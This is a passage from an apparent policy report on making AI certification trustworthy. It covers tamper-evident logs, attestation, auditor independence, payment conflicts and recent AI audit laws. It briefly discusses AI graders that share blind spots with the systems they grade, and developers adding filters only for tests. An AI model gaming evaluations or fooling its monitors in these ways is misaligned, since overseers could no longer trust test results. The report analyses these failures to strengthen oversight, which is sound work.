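| Written reasons for any departure | Who departed from the plan, and on what stated grounds | That the stated grounds were the real ones |
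| Hardware attestation | Which program and model files produced the output | That the test was a good one, or that customers get the same model |

**Advance registration** works best when the plan also specifies which data the tester may discard. FIDO's requirements, for example, allow laboratories to exclude data only for predetermined causes unrelated to the scores. A fixed plan is useful even when an official departs from it. The Elevidys trial had named its main measure and required *p*-value in advance, so everyone could see that the FDA had approved the drug even though the trial missed its goal.

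Reports on AI models often lack this information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria include whether a report states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. Reporting this doesn't stop a tester from running a test five times and then registering the plan that gave the best result. The custodian of the test data could prevent that by releasing the test questions only after the tester registers a plan.

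**Simultaneous delivery** of the test report to the vendor and the certifier is easy to arrange, but FIDO requires its laboratories to give the vendor a copy first. This lets the vendor point out honest mistakes, such as a test of the wrong software version, but it also gives the vendor time to press for more favorable wording. It would be better to send the same file to both at once and have the vendor submit any corrections in writing, so that the regulator could compare the original with the corrected version.

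Careful record-keeping is not enough if a laboratory can alter its logs. FIDO requires laboratories to record every attempt, with the time, the tester, the expected outcome and the actual one. The laboratory keeps the log, and FIDO can ask to see it. A laboratory that changed its log before FIDO asked might get away with it.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, makes such changes visible. Suppose a log has 400 entries, and the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 137 from a fail to a pass, every fingerprint from 137 to 400 changes. A laboratory that controls the whole log could recalculate them, so it has to send the final fingerprint to an outside witness as soon as testing ends. This creates no confidentiality problem because the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the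 log's contents. A digital signature would also show whose key signed the log.

A correct fingerprint can still mislead if it covers only part of a file. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the file. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were valid only for the part that the software had read.

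Ghanem and Al-Bander would attach three statements to every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For an AI test, the tester would record how many trials it started as well as how many it scored.

**Raw data** let a second tester regrade the answers and recalculate the score. They can also make retesting cheaper. FIDO sometimes allows a laboratory to retest changed software on recordings from the earlier test, if the vendor has never received them. FIDO laboratories must keep samples, reports and logs for three years. Face-verification certificates also last three years, but the 2024 policy lists no expiry date on certificates for login components. A laboratory could therefore discard the evidence for a component while its certificate is still valid. An AI scheme should keep the data for at least as long as the certificate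 lasts, plus some time for complaints.

For some AI tests, publishing everything would be unsafe. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends publishing the method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would withhold material such as weapons-related questions and working attacks, or share it only with trusted bodies. A certifier could follow this by giving a regulator the complete transcripts and publishing the score and the transcripts' fingerprint.

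Even complete data from one test do not reveal earlier failures. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, and that certificates include all the test results supporting them. A full testing history would be especially useful in AI, where a developer can run the same test hundreds of times in a day.

Written reasons are useful mainly because other people can compare them with the evidence, and later with other cases, so they are much less useful if nobody outside the certifier can read them. FIDO's laboratories must explain departures from the test guidelines and describe any abnormal cases they excluded. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues also ask for notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. If a certifier gives "unrepresentative data" as its reason for voiding a failed test, a reader can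 check whether it also voids passed tests for the same reason.

**Hardware attestation** uses the secure enclaves described earlier, in which the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it runs. With logs alone, a tester could invent a whole run before the witness received anything. Attestation makes this much harder because only the approved program has the key to sign the results.

An attacker who breaks into the enclave could still forge the signed fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander also stress that attestation proves which code ran, not that the code behaved correctly. Attestation could expose a filter the developer added only for the test if the signed fingerprint covers the filter and someone compares that fingerprint with the product.

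### What if the tester and the tested system share a model?

In AI testing, separate bodies can fail together in a way that BRE and the BBA did not have to worry about. Testers increasingly use language models to grade answers, read logs or look for suspicious behaviour. If the grader belongs to the same model family as the system it is grading, the two may miss the same things, and a trick that works on the system may also work on its grader, even if they belong to different companies.

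Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, instead of calling the auditor either independent or not.

| Scale | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| Shared technology | Same model family and version, prompts, safety filters and hosting | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |
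| Evidence | The system's own account | Records produced under attestation or an equivalent proof |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's auditor who used the tested company's model and relied on the system's own account would therefore get 0. A laboratory in the FIDO scheme would get 2 for control, since the vendor chooses and pays it. A developer that won't disclose which models and tools it uses can get at most 1 for shared technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditor's impartiality but doesn't address shared technology or evidence that someone could have altered.

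The case for the second scale rests on some simple probability. Suppose that the system and its AI auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If an auditor and another evaluator each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults are missed by both. If they always miss the same faults, that figure is 10%, and the auditor adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, it is about 5%.

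That correlation is not an arbitrary choice. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. The number of independent opinions from *n* equally correlated judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

and with *n* = 9 a correlation of 0.44 gives two. Buying models from several vendors therefore helps less than one might expect. But those judges were scoring text and not auditing systems, so the correlation in a real audit could be quite different.

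How much adding judges helps depends on why they miss faults. Nine judges would all miss about 4.6% of faults if some faults defeat every model of a certain kind, but only 0.9% if some faults are merely harder to spot than others. Data on pairs of judges fit both explanations, so researchers would need to study groups of three or more to tell which is right.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how different audits would perform on four kinds of fault. An internal team that used the audited system's own model family and ordinary logs would report 5.9% of the missed faults of two kinds and none of the other two. An outside firm with different technology and attested records would report at least 77.3% of each kind. These percentages are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured in real audits. Changing two of the assumptions can move the 5.9% figure to as low as 2.0% or as high as 15.7%.

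For the kind of fault each handles worst, an internal team with different technology and attested records would report 51.6%, while an outside firm that uses the audited system's model family would report 8.9%. This seems to suggest that a company should change its auditor's software before changing its auditor, but only if an internal team reports enough of the faults it finds. The calculation assumes that it reports 60%. If it reported only 10%, perhaps because its managers had a launch to protect, its figure would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. A tester can know about a problem and still not report it, as BRE did when it omitted the boards from the Celotex report.

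Taking the lowest grade has a drawback too. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. The internal team with different technology would fail because it gets only 1 for control, even though it does better in the calculation than an audit that gets 2 on every scale (51.6% against 45.8%). They therefore treat their minimums as provisional. For now, a certifier could publish all three grades so that buyers can see where an audit is weak.

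A simpler precaution is to use as little AI as possible in the checks that decide the result. A short program can count failures and apply the decision rule, and anyone can rerun it. Where grading requires judgement, it is more important for humans to check a sample of the grades if the AI grader and the tested system share a model family.

None of the three scales covers the certifier's decision, so even an audit graded 3 does not rule out an override. Ghanem and Al-Bander do require a named person, never an AI system, to sign the auditor's opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

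## What happens when the company being certified pays the certifier?

Vendors in the FIDO scheme choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, as companies in most other industries do. A tester or certifier known for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, and then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements.

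### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of factories that could cause heavy pollution. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent their readings to the state's pollution control board, which decided whether to act.

Each factory hired its own auditor, but the rules included safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify firms that filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably making up readings.

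The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 factories for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

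Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
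| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, in which factories hired their own auditors, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system, in which factories did not hire them, cut that by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the drop wasn't just the result of the new system attracting more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not hired it.

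The auditors had no power to waive the limit, so they reported false readings that met it. A rule against overrides would not have stopped them, but the cluster of readings just below the limit exposed them. The owner of an AI certification scheme could look for similar clusters in its testers' results. A cluster alone would not prove cheating, since an honest developer might improve a system only until it passes. In Gujarat, back-checks found no such cluster, which ruled out that explanation.

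About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

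The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The board's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate measurement changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on it.

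The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Two comparisons offer some clues, although the researchers did not randomise either. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also reported more accurately at factories that were still paying them. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

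An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore gain little. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check them. The experiment changed the incentives of testers, so it offers only indirect evidence about certifiers.

### Competition for lenient inspectors

Studies of other industries lack the random assignment used in Gujarat, but they support the same conclusion. In California, drivers took their cars to private garages for emissions inspections. The economist Thomas Hubbard found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

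*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In a sense, competition benefited drivers, who wanted a pass, but the extra pollution harmed everyone else.

Credit ratings offer a rare comparison of two ways to pay for the same judgement. Investors used to pay agencies to rate bonds, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's before Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that while only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, the difference disappeared because its ratings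 rose, but only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

Rating agencies have also overridden their own measurements. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many loans and divide them into slices of different risk. A leading agency used a model to calculate how large the safest slice, rated AAA, could be. Its analysts often allowed a larger one, and made the biggest adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. Deals with bigger adjustments later had worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three letter grades lower.

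The analysts may have sincerely believed that they knew something the model did not account for. If so, their judgement should have made the ratings more accurate, but the downgrades suggest that it made them less accurate.

Outside scrutiny can limit this kind of leniency. Han Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings improved after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same companies (*Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, 2014). An AI certifier might likewise be more careful if someone with a different source of income published results for the same systems.

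### When does a false pass pay?

A tester that honestly fails a client may lose that client, but a tester caught faking a pass may lose all of them. Let *s* be the share of the tester's future profits that comes from the client, *q* the chance that the client leaves after an honest failure, and *d* the chance that someone exposes a false pass and puts the tester out of business. A false pass is profitable if

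*sq* > *d*.

If a client provides 10% of the tester's profits and has a 50% chance of leaving, a 5% risk of exposure is enough to deter a false pass. If the client provides 80%, the risk of exposure has to be at least 40%.

Competition increases *q*, because a disappointed client can easily find another tester. Back-checks increase *d*. If they covered 20% of tests and always exposed a false result, a tester could not profit from faking a pass for a client that provided less than 20% of its profits, even if that client was certain to leave. But the formula assumes that most of the tester's clients can pass honestly, because a tester whose clients would mostly fail has little honest business to lose.

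The best argument for letting developers pay is that a tester's reputation is its main asset. A developer with a safe product wants a certificate that buyers believe, so it has reason to avoid a tester known to be lenient. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined whether financial auditors warned investors that a struggling company might fail. It found no significant link between these warnings and the fees that auditors earned from the company for other services. It concluded that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation mattered more to auditors than the fees.

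The auditor's reputation did not protect investors in Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) blame this financial dependence for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. Andersen collapsed in 2002.

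Yet the $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. According to the formula, even a small risk of exposure should have deterred the firm. The partners who handled Enron had different incentives, because losing that one client could have ruined their careers. A limit on how much a firm earns from one client would therefore not have helped. The limit would have to apply to the people who run the audit, or at least to their office.

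Companies still pay their auditors, but after Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required lead partners to rotate every five years. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require this.

The inspections seem to have helped. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms. These auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. But the reforms did not make audits reliably good. Brundage and colleagues note that the board found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022. That figure probably overstates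 the problem, since the board chooses many audits because they look risky.

### What each conflict rule prevents

Rules on conflicts of interest each close a particular channel through which a client can influence its tester or certifier.

| Rule | Channel it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No contingent fee (payment that depends on the result) | A reward for a pass | Hope of repeat business |
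| No mutual financial interest | Shared profits from investments, loans or joint ventures | Dependence on fees |
| Cap on revenue from one client | Fear of losing a client the firm cannot survive without | Individual staff who depend on one client |
| No consulting for the client | A second fee to protect, and the awkwardness of failing a product that followed the firm's own advice | Hope of consulting work after the audit relationship ends |
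| No equity for lead auditors | Personal gain if a certificate raises the client's value | Shares held by other staff |
| Rotation | Friendships, and the prospect of many more years of fees | The next auditor's wish to be hired |
| Cooling-off period | A job offer as a reward, and loyalty to recent colleagues | Offers for after the period ends |
| Disclosure | Secrecy about the conflict | The conflict itself |

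Rotating auditors achieves little when the client chooses the replacement, as happened under Gujarat's three-year limit. A factory that lost a lenient auditor could look for another, and every auditor knew this. Rotation also loses what the departing auditor has learned about the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as is probably the case with a frontier AI developer.

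Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure works better when the reader is a specialist, such as an accreditation body that can refuse to accept the tester.

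AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, applies several of these rules to AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, it says payment should not depend on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. But evaluators founded the Forum, and while they have good reason to protect their profession's reputation, they also have a reason to avoid rules that would put them out of work.

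The main difficulty in AI is that few qualified people are independent of developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation employed only a few hundred full-time staff. Many experts own shares in a developer because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. If a former employee still has $2 million in shares, and a failed certification would lower their value by 5%, honestly reporting a failure would cost that person $100,000.

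Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. How to treat index funds that include AI companies is still unsettled. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. A firm could abuse this by appointing a figurehead while the subcontractor did the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, because it would put their reputations at risk.

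A cap on the share of revenue from one client is also hard to apply. Other professions commonly become concerned about dependence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to stay within 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%. A firm that audits only frontier AI developers may not find that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the field might need a higher cap, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients. By the formula above, a higher cap would be safe only if someone checked the auditors' work more often.

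Rules on staff moving between evaluators and developers are useful mainly because they don't require anyone to prove bias. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, would rather see critics challenge specific decisions than staff moves, and points out that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because expertise is rare. That approach is fair to the individuals, but outsiders often cannot see enough of an evaluator's work to judge its decisions.

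The paper by Brundage and colleagues illustrates how common such ties are. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was OpenAI's policy chief and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million from donors including current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Another donor was AIUC, a startup that insures the AI agents it certifies. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, and the paper says that payment by insurers deserves particular attention. AIUC would benefit from that argument, though the argument may still be right.

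Regulators have not settled how strict to be about independence either. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent outside evaluators of the most powerful AI models must be.

### Who else could choose and pay?

The developer is still the auditor's customer under conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. They did not recommend a particular one because there was too little evidence.

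**A regulator could assign the tester.** Gujarat adopted this approach statewide in 2015. Software assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor the board can choose them, and the factory pays a fixed fee. The developer can therefore keep paying as long as it cannot pick the tester or negotiate the price. J-PAL reports no figures on the audits' accuracy since the change.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because testers specialise. An expert in pathogens may know little about hacking, so the regulator would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of test, and some lists might contain only two or three names. A fee set too low would encourage testers to skip work. Good testers would also have less reason to improve if bad ones got just as many assignments, so an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could be important.

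Developers would want the right to reject a tester, for example one that also works for a competitor. But each rejection gives the developer back some power to choose its tester. If one of five testers is lenient, a random draw selects it 20% of the time. If the developer can first reject two of the strict ones, that rises to 33%. The regulator should therefore allow only rejections with documented reasons.

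**Developers could pay into a shared fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors chosen by the non-profit. Assessors would need a track record and good security, would rotate between companies, and could report interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money.

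A fund would stop a developer from rewarding its own assessor, but assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. If contributions were voluntary and five companies paid equal amounts, any of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the budget, which is more than the 10–15% that worries other professions. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that buys them. The Gujarat experiment does not settle whether such a fund would work, because the researchers, not the factories, raised the money for the central pool.

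**Taxpayers could pay.** The UK AI Security Institute already tests models with public money. Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at over 100. Developers can't cut that budget, but ministers could, and they may not welcome a report that hurts a successful national company. Public bodies also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for tests that developers need in order to sell their products, although a levy on developers could reimburse the government.

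Several proposals would have governments license private bodies, often called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these bodies. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. AIUC's founders give much the same reason for their own certificate.

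Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. The Institute for Law & AI explains in another article that lower risks let insurers charge less and attract more customers, and that any reduction in risk after they sell a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor driving.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more sceptical, because insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Mandatory insurance for developers might work better, because an insurer could refuse cover until it got access. But a developer could also look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

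A deeper problem is that insurers bear only a small share of the damage from very large disasters. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurer's liability is limited to $500 million, the expected damage is $1 billion a year but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. The insurer would therefore spend at most $5 million a year to remove a danger that costs society 200 times as much. It could also collect premiums for decades before a rare disaster revealed that its tests were poor.

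Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against such disasters. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join the scheme and pay a fee based on their risk. The government could bear far larger losses than an insurer could, and it could reward safer developers directly. But it would need a trustworthy measure of each developer's risk to set the fee, so someone would still have to decide who does the testing. Trout also acknowledges that a government could not pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival.

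Insurance also fits poorly with a fixed threshold. If a system has a failure rate of 7% and the threshold is 5%, an insurer would naturally charge more, which would in effect let the developer pay for a waiver. The law could prevent this by requiring a system to pass before anyone can sell the policy. But the insurer would then lose a sale whenever a system failed, so it too would have a reason to prefer a lenient tester.

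## What independence do AI laws now require?

Nearly every AI law or bill that calls for an outside assessor lets the assessed company choose and pay it, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. ("Assessor" here covers auditors, IVOs and European notified bodies, some of which neither run tests nor issue certificates.) Most of these laws ban the most obvious conflicts of interest, and a few give the assessor strong rights to see records and models. But hardly any base the outcome on a measured threshold set by someone other than the company, so there is rarely a threshold for the assessor to override.

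The table compares six sets of rules. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and California's SB 813 became law in 2026. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress, and the table shows the version its sponsors introduced in July 2026. The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state designates to assess products before sale. A separate EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

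| Rules | Who chooses and pays | Main conflict rule | Access | Who receives the results | Who decides | Binding outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | Developer | No financial interest in the developer | Access rules in the act | Developer first, then the state and the public | Auditor gives an opinion; attorney general enforces | None |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Assessed company | No contingent fees; no control by the company | Whatever the contract allows | The law doesn't say | IVO gives an opinion with no direct legal effect | None |
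| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Independence from the AI industry | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Government and developer at the same time | IVO advises; Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model | None |
| EU notified bodies | Provider | No part in making the system; no conflicting consultancy | Test and training data; the model as a last resort | Provider; other bodies learn of refusals | Notified body | Only if a technical standard supplies one |
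| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer | Evaluators must be independent | Adequate access, information and time | The EU's AI Office, through the developer | Developer, under Commission supervision | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | No role in the tool; no job or financial interest | Data from the employer or vendor | The public, in summary | Nobody gives a verdict | None, though the law defines the measurement |

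### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), it closely resembles California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, except that it also requires audits. New York's legislators considered a yearly audit in an early version of their law, the RAISE Act, but dropped the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

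That description is fair, but the auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. The act applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, they must each publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. An independent third party must audit it every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explains any deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

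The framework has to include thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. Suppose two companies use the same test of whether a model can help with pathogens. One promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 30%, and the other sets the limit at 60%. Both release models that score 45% and add no extra safeguards. An auditor would report a deviation at the first company and none at the second, even though the models are equally dangerous. A developer that wants clean audits therefore has a reason to promise less.

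A developer can also change its promise. Levi and colleagues note that it has 30 days to publish a material modification, with a justification. The first company could raise its limit to 50%, release the model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. An auditor could then honestly report that the company had complied. Public criticism might deter such an obvious move, and the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. But the auditor would still have no number that the developer can't change.

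Illinois's rules on independence are fairly short. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. This excludes shareholders but not auditors who hope the developer will renew their contract. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access, reporting, retention and publication rules among the bill's audit provisions.

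The developer gets the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It would be safer for the developer and the state to receive the report at the same time, for the reasons that apply to FIDO's laboratories. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers.

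### Voluntary schemes in California, Connecticut and Virginia

California will designate qualified assessors as IVOs under an act that the governor approved on 9 September 2026 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The act expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO before it develops or sells an AI system.

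Under its conflict rule, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free of the company's control and does not depend on it for operations or management. When the agency writes procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, it must consider, among other things, misleading reports, poor records and conflicts that impair independence.

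SB 813 is weaker on access and publication. It gives IVOs no legal right to see a model, so their access depends on their bargaining power. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the report does not have to include the results of individual assessments, such as which companies fell short.

The agency must set up working groups on standards, and these must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies will therefore help write the criteria for the bodies that assess them. Including competitors may stop one company from tailoring the criteria to itself, but it wouldn't stop the companies from agreeing on lax criteria.

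A company might still want an assessment for legal reasons. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the existence of an audit under a standard identified through the act is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This rewards careful developers, but also those that find a lenient IVO. SB 813 doesn't limit how many IVOs a company can try or require it to publish unfavourable reports. The other side in a lawsuit might obtain those reports, but customers probably would not.

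An applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency could require firm pass marks when it writes the criteria, but the act does not oblige it to. If the agency leaves the choice to each IVO, one might require a failure rate below 1% and another below 5%, and both could hold California's designation.

Other states are more cautious. Connecticut has set up a pilot for up to five IVOs, and Virginia has chosen to study the idea. Five is enough to compare methods, particularly if several IVOs assess the same system. If each assesses a different system, nobody can tell whether differences in the results come from the systems or the assessors.

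### The FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors and simultaneous reports

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is bipartisan but not close to becoming law. It reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

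Another sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan was still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, but that he was not formally on the new bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will die, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

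The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside review. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. This second review avoids the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because an IVO could criticise a developer for promising too little.

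Under Section 3, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs that prove their independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also write rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their funding and check their own staff for ties to the industry. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date.

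An IVO would lose its licence if it materially failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule gives IVOs a strong incentive to report problems, and might even encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later point to a warning.

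Section 4 bars ordinary compliance auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids contingent fees. Section 5 has no such rules for IVOs, although their job is more important, so this protection would depend on the Under Secretary's regulations. An IVO would also depend heavily on each client, because probably only a few companies would count as very large developers.

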